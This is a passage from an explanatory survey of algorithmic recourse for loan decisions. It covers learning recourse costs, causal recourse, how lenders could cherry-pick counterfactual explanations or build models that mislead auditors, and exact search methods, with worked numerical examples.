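Few people could say how many times easier it is to change their address than their income, but most could say which is easier. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, convert such answers into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of deriving scores from pairwise contests. It gives every feature f a strength βf and sets the probability that someone judges f easier to change than g at

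exp(βf) / (exp(βf) + exp(βg))

The cost of changing f is then −βf.

Suppose a survey compares loan amount, income and years in the job, with 30 answers for each pair. Respondents choose loan amount over income 20 times, income over years 20 times, and loan amount over years 24 times. Values of exp(β) of 4 for loan amount, 2 for income and 1 for years reproduce these results exactly, since 4/(4+2) and 2/(2+1) both equal 20/30, and 4/(4+1) equals 24/30. The costs are the negative logarithms of these values, which are −1.39, −0.69 and 0.

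Knowing the exact order of the features by how easy they are to change would not be enough to choose between plans. Rawal and Lakkaraju prove this by comparing a plan that changes loan amount and age with one that changes address and income. They calculate the probability that the first plan is easier by averaging the Bradley–Terry probabilities over every pair of features, one from each plan. If exp(β) is 10 for loan amount, 3 for address, 2 for income and 1 for age, that probability is 0.55. If the values are 10, 9, 8 and 1, the order is the same but the probability falls to 0.32.

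Averaging ignores how many changes a plan contains, so a plan with two equally difficult changes counts as no harder than a plan with one change of that difficulty. It also ignores amounts, so a raise of €1,000 counts the same as a raise of €12,000.

Adding up the effort scores instead has a different problem. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between strengths, so adding the same number to every score fits the survey equally well. If that number is 2, the three scores become 0.61, 1.31 and 2. Borrowing less and earning more then totals 1.92, slightly less than the 2 for staying longer in the job. If the number is 3, the same plan totals 3.92, more than the 3 for staying. The survey answers don't show which number is right, so a designer who wants to add scores has to set the zero point in some other way.

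Comparing single features can also produce silly questions, such as whether race or national origin is easier to change. Rawal and Lakkaraju suggest asking people to compare whole plans instead, and counting a preferred plan as a win for each of its features over each feature of the other plan. In simulations, this recovered the strengths of 20 features, but the researchers had generated the answers from the Bradley–Terry model itself. Their earlier paper, *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020), proposed getting the comparisons from experts, who could easily judge that raising income is harder than changing the number of bank accounts. The resulting difficulty scores are the same for everybody.

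Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on people, using separate weights for each person. In a first interview, 41 participants each made 25 choices between plans for imaginary refused loans. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and used the results as weights in a range-scaled L1 distance, so the size of each change counted too. In a second interview, each participant made 15 choices between a plan that was nearer under plain L1 and one that was nearer under their own weights. Participants chose the personally weighted plan 80.2 percent of the time, and only two of the 41 preferred the plain one in most cases. Shared weights had done badly in the pilot, so the gain seems to come from making the weights personal.

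In the interviews, participants also described limits that no weighted sum captures, because a sum lets an easy change in one feature compensate for an impossible change in another. One participant would not consider any plan that needed a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out income rises of more than 20 percent, which would have required a new job. The researchers' final model first discards plans that exceed any of a person's limits and then ranks the rest by personal distance. It predicted 27 of 32 choices, but the researchers had based the model on the same interviews. Rounding the amounts in a plan made no difference to its appeal.

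Many of the participants came through student mailing lists and personal contacts, and none had actually been refused a loan. A lender might also struggle to get 25 comparisons from each applicant it refuses.

Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, address the shortage of answers by using language models as labellers, with prompts that set out what a cost should reflect. They also propose four metrics to test whether popular cost functions meet the minimal requirements for a meaningful distance. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model performed best, but only when language models helped to scale them up, and the researchers recommend using the two together in practice. This combination could give lenders a better shared cost function, but without information from the applicant, a language model can't determine how hard she would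 find it to change her credit score.

### Offering options when costs are unknown

A lender that doesn't know an applicant's costs can offer her several plans, chosen so that people with different costs would each find one they could manage. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, generate many plausible cost functions for this purpose. For each one, their method picks a random set of features that a person might be willing to change and draws random preferences among them. It measures the size of a change by a random mixture of the number of steps and the percentile shift, and makes changes to preferred features cheaper. It then looks for the set of plans S with the lowest expected minimum cost:

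(1/M) Σᵢ min over s in S of Costᵢ(x, s)

M is the number of sampled cost functions, and Costᵢ is the cost under the i-th function. The formula takes the minimum because a person needs only one good plan.

The table gives a small invented example for the loan applicant, with two sampled cost functions. Getting a raise is easy for her under the first, and staying in her job is easy under the second.

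| Plan | Cost if raises are easy | Cost if staying is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| €12,000 more | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 more years | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| €6,000 and 1.5 years more | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the lender can send only one plan, the mixed one is best. If it can send two, it should send the other two, whose expected minimum cost is 0.2 because one of them costs 0.2 whichever cost function she has. Any pair that includes the mixed plan has an expected minimum cost of 0.3.

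Yadav and colleagues tested their method on simulated users, each with a hidden cost function. They counted a user as satisfied if at least one of ten plans had a cost below 1 under that function. On the Adult census data, their method satisfied 75.8 percent of users, compared with 49.9 percent for the integer-programming method of Ustun and colleagues and 2.5 percent for DiCE. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, it satisfied 83.7 percent, compared with 65.8 percent for the method of Ustun and colleagues. Yadav and colleagues report that their method still gave good results with as few as three plans per person.

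They ran one simple search with different objectives to find out where the gain came from. It satisfied about 10 percent of users when it minimised distance or the number of changes, and 49.8 percent when it minimised expected minimum cost. When it maximised the differences between plans, it satisfied no users. Variety among plans helps only if it matches how people's costs differ.

In the main tests, the hidden cost functions came from the same distribution as the sampled ones, which favours the method. Yadav and colleagues found that the method still worked when the sampled functions counted steps and the hidden ones counted percentiles, or the reverse. But the researchers designed both kinds of function, and real applicants' costs may not resemble either.

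Their test with human judges does not settle that question, because the judges evaluated plans against preferences that the researchers had made up. The judges received the profiles and preferences of 100 synthetic users and chose between plans on their behalf. They preferred the new method's plans for 57 percent of the users and those of Ustun and colleagues for 25 percent, and had no preference for the rest.

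### When one action changes several features

Distances that use personal weights or sampled cost functions still add up the changes in a person's file as though each took separate work. Suppose pay at the applicant's company rises by €2,000 with every year of service. If she stays, each year adds 2 to her total through income and 4 through time in the job. She makes up her shortfall of 12 in two years, when she earns €44,000 and has four years of service.

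The L1 over MAD distance to that future file is 4/10 + 2/2 = 1.4, so staying appears harder than getting a €12,000 raise, at 1.2. But the €4,000 comes automatically with the two years. If the distance counts only what she has to do, staying scores 2/2 = 1.0 and becomes the easier option. Adding up all the feature changes overstated the effort of staying by 40 percent and reversed the advice.

Causal methods avoid this double counting by counting only the effort of the action itself. Plečko and colleagues restate an earlier formulation that searches for the least-effort action that gives a high enough probability of approval, and uses a causal model to predict what else the action will change.

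The calculation is very sensitive to errors in the causal model. In the example where the lender looks at income minus spending, a person who spends a share α of every extra euro needs a raise of €5,000/(1 − α) to close a gap of €5,000. That is €25,000 if α is 0.8 and €50,000 if α is 0.9, so a lender that mistook one value for the other would recommend a raise twice or half as large as the person needs.

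Even a large number of ordinary records may not be enough to choose the right causal model. Plečko and colleagues construct two models that produce identical data but can give different answers about recourse. Their example can be put in terms of a training course and a test score. People who have not taken the course score 0 on average, people who have taken it score 1 on average, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 1. In the first model, a person who scores half a point above average without the course would also score half a point above average with it. In the second, the same person would score half a point below average with it. Someone who now scores 0.5 without the course would therefore score 1.5 after taking it in the first model and be approved, but would still score 0.5 in the second and be rejected. Because each person appears in the data only once, either with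 or without the course, the records are the same under both models.

Plečko and colleagues call the assumptions of methods that need a fully specified causal model "too stringent for most practical applications". They assume that it is known which features influence which, but not the exact size of each effect. Instead, they make an assumption about how a person's results before and after an action are related, and they provide a way to test it on data that record the same people at both times. A lender could run that test only if it recorded what the applicants it refused did next. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) looks for actions while leaving open which features influence which.

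## Picking an explanation after seeing the alternatives

Researchers have not settled which distance best measures effort, so a lender can defend several. It can also generate an explanation with each and send the one that suits it. An applicant or auditor would find this hard to detect, because every valid explanation is true of the model and they usually see only the one the lender sent.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes what a provider might gain from choosing which explanation to give. A bank whose model favours one demographic group could tell a refused applicant that twice the income would have got her the loan, without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would also have got it. A campaigner for stricter immigration rules could mention language skills but never government support when explaining a model of how well immigrants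 integrate. A recruiter could tell a candidate that Python on her CV would have got her an interview, and show a paid advertisement for a Python course beside the explanation. A provider could also give manageable advice to the applicants it wants and tell the others to do something much harder, such as doubling their income.

Providers can get the explanation they want by switching to another method, changing a method's settings, or rerunning a method that involves chance until it gives a convenient answer. Goethals and colleagues note that switching to a different type of explanation for some applicants might attract attention because the format would change. Changing the settings is less conspicuous. DiCE, for example, accepts a list of the features it may change, so a provider that takes sex off the list will never get an explanation that mentions it. Providers can also tamper with the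 training data or the model itself, but they don't need to do either to select an explanation.

### How much choice the methods give

Goethals and colleagues show what ten methods returned for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset with 14 features. SEDC, which tries the most promising changes first, changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, while DiCE changed only the applicant's other investments. WIT, which looks for the closest real case with the other outcome, changed all 14 features, including sex. One method found no counterfactual.

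Such differences follow from the methods' design. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that many methods directly optimise particular quality measures. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that on the ionosphere dataset, DiCE changed 2.2 features on average, Growing Spheres changed 14.0, and the search method of Wachter and colleagues changed 29.9.

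Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how far a provider could exploit this. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets and explained 200 cases per model with 12 methods, which gave 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods produce counterfactuals, although four are versions of NICE. The other two are SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributed to the model's output, and Anchors, which finds a rule that is enough to keep the decision unchanged.

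They used two measures. If F is the set of all features and Eₘ the set that method m names for a given person, then

relative feature exclusion = share of F missing from at least one Eₘ

relative feature span = share of F present in at least one Eₘ

Suppose a model uses income, years in the job, gender and savings. One method's explanation includes income and years, and another's includes income and gender. By choosing between them, the provider can leave out years, gender or savings. That is three of the four features, so the exclusion is 75 percent. The provider can also include income, years or gender, so the span is 75 percent too.

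With all ten counterfactual methods available, the average exclusion was 99.6 percent for both the random forests and the neural networks. The average span was 62.1 percent for the random forests and 63.3 percent for the neural networks. Adding SHAP and Anchors raised the span to about 73 percent.

The exclusion figure is less striking than it looks, because any short explanation leaves out most features even if nobody selected it. In the four-feature example, savings counts as avoidable although neither method's explanation includes it. The version of NICE designed to change few features altered 15.7 percent of them for the random forests and 13.9 percent for the neural networks, so its explanations alone left out about 85 percent.

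A fairer test is whether a provider could avoid a feature it dislikes in that short explanation by switching methods. All ten methods agreed on only 0.4 percent of features, so a provider could avoid about 97 percent of the features that the sparse version of NICE named. Even one alternative method would let the provider avoid more than half of them. DiCE left out 54 to 59 percent of those features, and SEDC left out 62 to 63 percent.

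Requiring providers to use methods that aim for small changes would not solve the problem. Four of the study's methods aim only for closeness or few changes, and a provider choosing among just those four could still avoid more than 80 percent of what appeared in the explanations from the sparse version of NICE.

Failed searches may inflate these numbers. GeCo changed about 74 percent of features on average, yet the span of all ten methods together was only 62 to 63 percent. The span can't be smaller than the share one method changes on the same cases, so the 74 percent probably covers only the cases where GeCo found a counterfactual. If the exclusion measure treats a failed search as an explanation that contains no features, one failure makes every feature count as avoidable for that person.

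The averages also treat all features alike, while an auditor cares about only a few. If a model approves only men, every valid counterfactual for a woman changes her gender, and no choice of method can hide it. A similar thing happened in monk3, a dataset with six features, where the exclusion for the neural network was 95.6 percent. This means an average of 0.26 unavoidable features per person, so every method named the same feature for at most about a quarter of people. Choosing among methods can hide the role of gender when it is one of several factors that could change the model's decision. On the Adult census data, which include sex and race, the average exclusion rounded to 100 percent for both models.

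Bringing a chosen feature into an explanation is harder, and usually means changing other features too. The methods with the widest span aim for plausible cases and change many features at once. A provider that wanted to blame working hours might have to send an explanation that also changes the person's age and country of birth.

Providers can choose among explanations this way without bad intent. Brughmans and colleagues cite interviews in which 84 percent of practitioners said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. They had no principled way to choose, so they used the method they knew best. An auditor therefore has to distinguish a provider that selected an explanation to hide something from one that picked its software out of habit.

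### What counts as cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the first precise definition. Let F be the set of models that the provider considers, M the set of explanation methods, and u the rule that scores explanations. The candidates for person x are

C(x) = { m(f, x) : f in F, m in M }

where m(f, x) is the explanation that method m gives for model f. The provider ranks the candidates by u and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Reporting anything other than the top candidate is cherry-picking. Some methods depend on a random seed, a number that determines all their chance steps, and the definition treats each seed as a separate method.

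Their main example is a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job, whose loan application the model rejects. The lender has five valid counterfactuals.

| | Income | Gender | Employment | Age | Features changed | Scaled Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| e2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
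| e3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| e4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The lender's rule is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, which is e1. From e1, the applicant would learn that a man with €3,000 more income would have got the loan. The lender doesn't want to reveal this, so it sends e3 instead. This is cherry-picking because it breaks the lender's own rule.

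If an auditor asks, the lender can say that it ranks explanations by Euclidean distance, with each feature scaled to its range. The ranges come from the applicant and the five candidates, so the lender divides differences in income by €10,000 and in age by 5, and a change of category counts as a difference of 1. The distance is √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 for e1 and √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 for e3. Under this rule, e3 comes first and the lender appears to have done nothing wrong. Hinns and colleagues use the term "omittance" for a provider leaving out part of what it did, such as the rule it used or the alternatives it tried.

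The gap of 0.019 is small, and other reasonable choices would remove or reverse it. Under L1 with the same scaling, both explanations are at a distance of 1.3, so the tie-breaking rule would decide between them. If the lender took the ranges from all its applicants, incomes would span €200,000 and ages 50 years. The Euclidean distances would then be 1.00011 for e1 and 1.00021 for e3, and the explanation that mentions gender would be the nearest again. An auditor who is told that the lender used scaled Euclidean distance should ask where the scale came from and when the lender chose it.

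The definition covers only whether a provider kept to its rule, and the rule itself can conceal a lot. A lender that always used Euclidean distance with the narrow ranges would send e3 without cherry-picking, and the applicant would learn just as little about the role of her gender. Hinns and colleagues assume the rule is sound and do not address its fairness.

It can also be unclear which rule counts as the provider's own. If the lender's real rule is "fewest changes, but avoid gender", an explanation that avoids gender may well be its top candidate. In their later examples, Hinns and colleagues still treat this as cherry-picking, because the explanation isn't the best one under the rule the lender states. Using the stated rule is more useful for an auditor, since it is the only one an outsider can check.

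The paper introduces the problem with a fictional case. Goethals and colleagues describe only hypothetical scenarios, and Brughmans and colleagues measure the opportunity for selection but do not show that any provider used it. None of these studies documents a real case, but we can infer little from this about how common selection is, because the person who receives a selected explanation cannot tell it from any other valid one.

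### An auditor who can rerun everything

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of auditor access. At the highest level, the auditor has the model, the methods, the code, the seeds and the ranking rule, at least as the provider states them.

To test what such an auditor could find, they used a random forest and the Adult data. An imaginary provider runs DiCE with ten seeds, which gives ten candidates per person. It claims to report the candidate with the smallest Euclidean distance, but it secretly avoids those that change sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor repeats the procedure for ten people and catches the provider, because some of the reported explanations are not the nearest of their ten candidates.

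The provider could have passed the audit of ten people by stating a different rule. In a second version, it says that it reports the candidate with the fewest changes, but it still avoids the three features. For the same ten people, every reported explanation has as few changes as the best candidate, so the auditor sees no discrepancy. When the audit covers 100 people, 8 of the reported explanations have more changes than necessary. At that rate, an audit of ten people chosen at random would reveal no discrepancy about 43 percent of the time.

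Counting changed features produces ties more often than measuring Euclidean distance. The count can take only a few values, so a provider can often find another explanation with the same count that does not mention sex. Euclidean distances are rarely equal, so a substitute is usually slightly further away.

The auditor in the second version compares only the number of changes, though. If the provider had also committed to a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first tied explanation in seed order, the auditor could work out which explanation each person should have received and detect many of the hidden substitutions. A provider that chooses the seed order afterwards can easily find one that suits a single applicant, but it would have much more trouble finding one that suits hundreds.

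The same holds for distances. In the five-candidate example, the lender needed only one defensible distance that ranked e3 nearest for one woman. If it must use that distance for everybody, another applicant's nearest counterfactual may be one that changes gender. Inconsistencies become easier to find as the audit covers more people, if the auditor holds the lender to one rule for all of them.

Rerunning a procedure cannot reveal what the provider left out of its description. If a provider tried 50 seeds and disclosed only the 10 that gave the most convenient results, those 10 would still reproduce perfectly. A provider could also state openly that its counterfactuals never change a person's sex, on the grounds that nobody could act on such advice. Its explanations would then follow the stated rule in every case and hide the role of sex just as well.

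### When the seeds are missing

Partial access is anything between a complete description and none. The provider may share its code but not its random seeds, or let the auditor query the model without seeing inside it. The auditor then can't reproduce a particular explanation, but might check whether the explanations as a whole look worse than they should. Hinns and colleagues tested whether this check works.

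They again explained a random forest trained on the Adult data, using DiCE's random search. This search replaces one feature in a person's file with a value from someone else in the training data and checks whether the decision changes. If no single replacement works, it tries two features at a time, then three, and stops at the first success. The researchers tried 50 seeds for the model and, separately, 50 for the search. They did this once with all features free to change and once with the sensitive ones fixed, for 200 runs in total. For each run, they averaged the number of changed features over the same 500 people.

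In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs with matching seeds, the restricted run needed fewer changes than the unrestricted one, even though fixing features removes options. The search stops at the first counterfactual that works, and keeping it away from some features can lead it to one with fewer changes sooner. A provider that hides the role of sex may therefore produce explanations that score better than an honest provider's.

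In the other 75 pairs the restricted run did no better, so the restriction does have a measurable effect on average. But an auditor has only one set of explanations, not matched pairs, and must judge whether its average falls outside the range that honest runs produce. Changing the seeds alone moved the averages about as much as the restriction did, and sometimes more. Measures of proximity and plausibility were no more helpful. The search seed mattered more than the model seed, and switching versions of DiCE mattered more than changing seeds within one version.

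These results come from one dataset and one family of methods, and the output of the random version of DiCE depends heavily on chance. A method that always returns the exact nearest counterfactual would vary much less from run to run, although a provider could still choose among several such methods.

The experiment also tests only general measures of quality, which are an indirect way to look for a missing feature. An auditor could instead count how often the explanations change a person's sex. Suppose unrestricted runs did so for 5 percent of people. The chance that none of 500 independent explanations would change sex is then 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in 100 billion. The count would therefore reveal a blanket ban on changing sex even if the averages looked normal, but a careful provider could avoid detection by letting a few such changes through. The count also wouldn't show that the provider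 meant to conceal anything, since many providers exclude sex to keep their advice useful. To make the comparison, the auditor would need to run an unrestricted search on the model, which some forms of partial access allow.

### When outsiders have only the explanations

At the lowest level of access, outsiders have only the explanations. Refused applicants might pool their letters, or a journalist might collect them. Hinns and colleagues prove that outsiders cannot detect cherry-picking in this setting if nothing limits the models, the methods or the ranking rule.

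If any model and any method are possible, some combination of the two would produce any conceivable explanation, so every conceivable explanation is a candidate. To clear the provider, an outsider would have to show that no other candidate ranks above the explanation in the letter. No procedure can show this in general when the ranking rule could be anything.

All three assumptions matter. Suppose outsiders knew that the provider ranks explanations by the number of changes. If every conceivable explanation were a candidate, one would always need only a single change, so outsiders could conclude from any letter with two changes that the provider had cherry-picked. That conclusion would be unjustified, because a real lender uses a particular model for which a single change may not be enough. The theorem describes how little outsiders can infer when they know nothing about the provider, so it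 doesn't apply to a lender whose model and rule are known.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the set of candidates is finite, but it is usually enormous. This makes it easier to prove that a provider cherry-picked than to prove that it didn't. One better candidate is enough to prove cherry-picking, and anyone who has it can check it at once, but an auditor may have to examine every candidate to establish that no better one exists. If the method involves chance, each new run might turn up an explanation that no earlier run had found.

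Outsiders can do more if the provider states what kind of model it uses. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a model that approves women who earn more than 50,000 and men who earn 50,000 or less. A refused woman earning 40,000 is told that she needed a higher income, while a refused man earning 60,000 is told that he needed a lower one. In a linear model, more income either helps everybody or hurts everybody. If the lender had said its model was linear, the two explanations together would prove that statement false.

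They state the general result in terms of the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of models can sort into two groups in every possible way. If the pooled explanations imply a more complicated pattern than the stated family can produce, the provider's account is wrong somewhere. Banks have long used simple linear scorecards, so the test might have some use in banking. A failed test would show that the provider misdescribed its model or its method, but not that it picked a convenient explanation from several honest ones.

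If a lender also discloses its distance, outsiders can test its explanations more precisely. With a linear model and weighted L1, the lender should name the same feature to every refused applicant, unless that feature cannot change enough or changes only in coarse steps. If one applicant's letter names income and another's names years in the job, both have good reason to ask the lender how it chose.

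### Taking the choice away from the provider

One response is to give people more explanations. Wachter and colleagues thought a varied set could be more helpful than the single closest counterfactual. Brughmans and colleagues consider sending all of them, which would leave the provider nothing to select, but they warn that this could overwhelm recipients and reveal too much about the model to competitors. A shorter list avoids both problems, but the provider then chooses what goes on it.

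*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* recommends combining several good methods to offer a richer set of explanations. This can protect against the quirks of any one method, but not against a provider that chooses which methods to combine. Brughmans and colleagues also warn that the disagreement between methods may reappear between ways of combining them. They prefer that providers document how they arrived at an explanation, including the choice of data, model and settings, and submit that reasoning to a third party.

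Another response is to set the rule for choosing an explanation before anyone sees the candidates. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) observed that a fixed order of preference over sets of features could make the explanation unique. If the lender in the five-candidate example had published an order that put fewer changes first, it would have had to send e1.

Hinns and colleagues also prefer rules set in advance to checks made afterwards. They recommend that developers let users control every random seed, and that providers disclose all their settings and the length of the search. That length should be counted in steps, because a time limit gives different results on different hardware. Where randomness is unavoidable, the provider should declare its seeds beforehand or follow a protocol that combines results from many seeds. Auditors should rerun the declared procedure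 and also vary it to see how much the explanations depend on the provider's choices.

Even a lender that declares its rule in advance can first choose the rule by its results. It could test ten distances on last year's applicants and commit to the one whose explanations mention gender least. It would then follow its declared rule, so an auditor who reran the procedure would find nothing wrong. Hinns and colleagues want regulators to agree on standard procedures for each field, such as banking. Goethals and colleagues want governments to set the framework and give the people affected a say in it. Such a standard would have to fix the reference population as well as the distance.

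## How the search for the nearest change can be misled

A lender that has to use a fixed distance and reference population must still find the nearest counterfactual under them. Many common methods do this by hill-climbing. They start from the applicant's real data and repeatedly make small changes that lower the total in Wachter and colleagues' formula, which is the distance plus a penalty for missing the target. When no small change lowers the total further, the search stops at a local minimum, a point with a lower total than those right around it, though a point elsewhere may have a much lower one.

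### A search that goes the wrong way

Suppose an applicant asks to repay a loan over 36 months. The model approves scores of at least 60, and hers is 48. The table shows what her score would be for different repayment periods, with everything else unchanged. The total is the squared shortfall plus the number of months changed, so λ is 1.

| Months | Score | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
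| 34 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| 35 | 47 | 1 | 170 |
| 36 (her request) | 48 | 0 | 144 |
| 37 | 49 | 1 | 122 |
| 40 | 52 | 4 | 68 |
| 44 | 56 | 8 | 24 |
| 48 | 60 | 12 | 12 |

The nearest counterfactual is 33 months, but the search lengthens the period instead, because going from 36 months to 35 raises the total from 144 to 170, while going to 37 lowers it to 122. The search stops just short of 48 months, and a larger λ brings it to the full 48. The applicant is correctly told that she would have got the loan over 48 months, but this change of 12 months is four times as large as the 3 months needed.

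Raising λ does not help the search find the shorter period, because it makes the barrier higher. Going from 36 months to 35 raises the total by 26 when λ is 1 and by 251 when λ is 10.

The result depends on where the search starts. If it began at 34.9 months, the total would fall in the direction of 33 months, and the search would find the nearest counterfactual there. The lender would still measure the distance from the 36 months the applicant requested, so moving the start by 1.1 months would cut the reported distance from 12 months to 3.

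Models built from decision trees pose a different difficulty because their scores stay flat and then jump, so most small changes have no effect and give the search no direction. Many methods for these models instead rely on rules of thumb, such as altering the path a case takes through one tree and checking whether the whole model's decision changes. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, report that such methods often find changes much larger than the minimum, sometimes more than ten times as large. They also warn that some people can get nearly minimal advice while others are told to make far larger changes than necessary.

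Such errors can affect groups differently even if nobody intends it. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) compared three search methods and three classes of model on five datasets. The extra distance that disadvantaged groups faced differed significantly between search methods (p = 0.014). It was largest with a method that looks up the nearest real case with the desired outcome, and the researchers suggest that this method penalises groups with few such cases in the data. The difference between model classes was not quite significant (p = 0.058), but with only five datasets, this is weak evidence that the class of model doesn't matter.

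### How a model can pass an audit of recourse costs

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a provider could use the search's dependence on its starting point to deceive an auditor. They built neural networks for which an ordinary search found recourse requiring changes of similar size for two groups. When they slightly altered one group's data before the search, it found recourse requiring much smaller changes for that group. A provider that knew the alteration could offer this easier recourse to the people it favoured, while an auditor who ran the ordinary search would see little or no difference between the groups. The provider here designs the model itself to mislead, which goes further than choosing among the explanations of a model that was not built to deceive.

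The researchers tested four methods: Wachter and colleagues' search, a variant that favours fewer changes, DiCE, and a method that draws counterfactuals towards typical cases with the desired outcome. They used two datasets. Communities and Crime has 99 features describing places in the United States, and the model predicts whether a community has violent crime. The researchers compared majority-Black communities with the others. For German Credit, they searched over seven numerical features and compared women with men.

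The effect was largest for Wachter and colleagues' search on the Communities and Crime dataset. The table gives the average distance to the counterfactuals that search found, using L1 distance with each feature's difference divided by its median absolute deviation (MAD).

| Communities | Ordinary model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority Black | 22.7 | 35.7 |
| Others | 19.1 | 35.3 |
| Others, after the slight alteration | 21.4 | 1.8 |

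In the manipulated model, the alteration cut the distance to recourse for the favoured group by a factor of about 20, but it had little effect in the ordinary model. An auditor comparing the two models without the alteration would have judged the manipulated one fairer, because its gap between the groups was only 0.4, compared with 3.6 in the ordinary model. Accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation either, since it was 80.9 percent for the manipulated model and 81.2 percent for the ordinary one. The alteration totalled 0.8 standard deviations across all 99 features.

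The other seven combinations of method and dataset gave reductions of 1.8 to 4.5 times. Slack and colleagues think the effect was larger on Communities and Crime because the dataset has more features, which makes such a model easier to build. The disguise did not always work well. With DiCE on that dataset, the average costs were 49.6 and 42.6, so an auditor would still have noticed a gap, though a much smaller one than in the ordinary model.

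Checking whether the counterfactuals were plausible would not have exposed the manipulation, because the closer counterfactuals that the search found after the alteration looked less like outliers than the more distant ones it found before.

These results show that the search can greatly overstate how much the favoured group must change to get recourse. The other group may also have had recourse through small changes, but the researchers did not report what the search would find after altering that group's data. If it did, the unfairness would come from offering such recourse to only one group. A community also can't act on a counterfactual as a loan applicant can, so the 20-fold figure is more a measure of how far an audit can go wrong than of harm to anyone.

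The provider also has to know which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because public agencies often publish their testing methods. They left open whether a model built to mislead one search would also mislead another.

### Making a step-by-step search harder to mislead

One response is to start the search from a different point. Slack and colleagues built new manipulated models for several starting rules and tested them on Communities and Crime. When Wachter and colleagues' search started at a random point, the reduction for the favoured group was still about fourfold. For the variant that favours fewer changes, a random start increased the reduction from 2.3-fold to 7.4-fold.

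Keeping the best result from several random starts, as Wachter and colleagues did, should work better than using one. In the repayment example, suppose the starting points are spread evenly between 24 and 60 months and the score keeps rising beyond both ends of the table. Any start below 35 months then leads to the nearest counterfactual, so one random start has a 31 percent chance of finding it, and ten independent starts have a 97 percent chance. But with 99 features, the starting points that lead to the nearest counterfactual may be so rare that even thousands of attempts miss them.

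Adding random noise to the real data before the search worked better. For the search of Wachter and colleagues, it cut the reduction to 1.2 times, with an accuracy of 75.3 percent, compared with 81.2 percent for an ordinary model. Accuracy fell less for two other methods, to about 80 percent. Noise removed nearly all of the advantage for the variant that favours fewer changes, and with the method based on typical cases, the alteration made the changes needed for recourse larger.

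An honest lender would not lose accuracy by adding noise to the search as a defence, because the noise doesn't change a finished model. Slack and colleagues present the loss of accuracy as a drawback of this defence, but the accuracies they report are for models built to mislead the noisy search. The noise would, however, give the lender another random seed to choose.

Letting the search change fewer features also helped. The researchers removed features from the search ten at a time, from 99 down to 59, and the recourse that required only small changes disappeared with little effect on accuracy. But the explanations can no longer show the role of the excluded features.

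Smaller models were also harder to manipulate. In a model with a quarter of the parameters, the reduction was much smaller, but accuracy fell from 80 to 72 percent. The researchers recommend using the smallest model that is accurate enough for its purpose. Unlike noise, this defence changes the model that makes the decisions, so any loss of accuracy would affect everyone the model assesses.

None of these defences addresses tampering with the training data. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, found that adding misleading cases increased the typical size of the change needed for recourse in 33 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and search method. It took more added cases to produce this increase with methods that aim for plausible counterfactuals, and two standard outlier detectors could not reliably identify the added cases.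 A better search would not undo the damage, because the tampering moves the decision boundary. The researchers left defences to future work.

### Proving that nothing nearer exists

A stronger response to a misleading search is an exact method, which proves that no nearer counterfactual exists. It examines or rules out every possibility, so its result doesn't depend on where it starts. In the main experiment of Slack and colleagues, another search found counterfactuals at an average distance of 1.8 for the favoured group. The nearest counterfactuals can't be further away than those, so an exact search would have found an average of at most 1.8, and the auditor would have known that the reported average of 35.3 was wrong.

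Karimi and colleagues translate the model and the distance into logical formulas and give them to a solver, a program that can determine whether any case satisfies them all. In the repayment example, suppose the applicant can change the period by up to 24 months. The solver first checks whether any period within 12 months of her request would get the loan. It finds one, then finds one within 6 months and one within 3. When it checks within 1.5 months, it proves there is none, so the nearest counterfactual is further away. The method then keeps halving the gap between 1.5 and 3 months. After ten checks in total, it has a counterfactual at 3 months and a proof that there is none within 2.97.

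The size of the remaining gap can matter. Karimi and colleagues tested a random forest on a credit dataset, with distances scaled from 0 to 1. When they stopped the search at a gap of 0.001, the counterfactuals were on average 39 percent as far away as the nearest real case with the other outcome. When they stopped at 0.00001, this fell to 3 percent. An auditor therefore needs to know the gap at which the search stopped as well as the distance measure.

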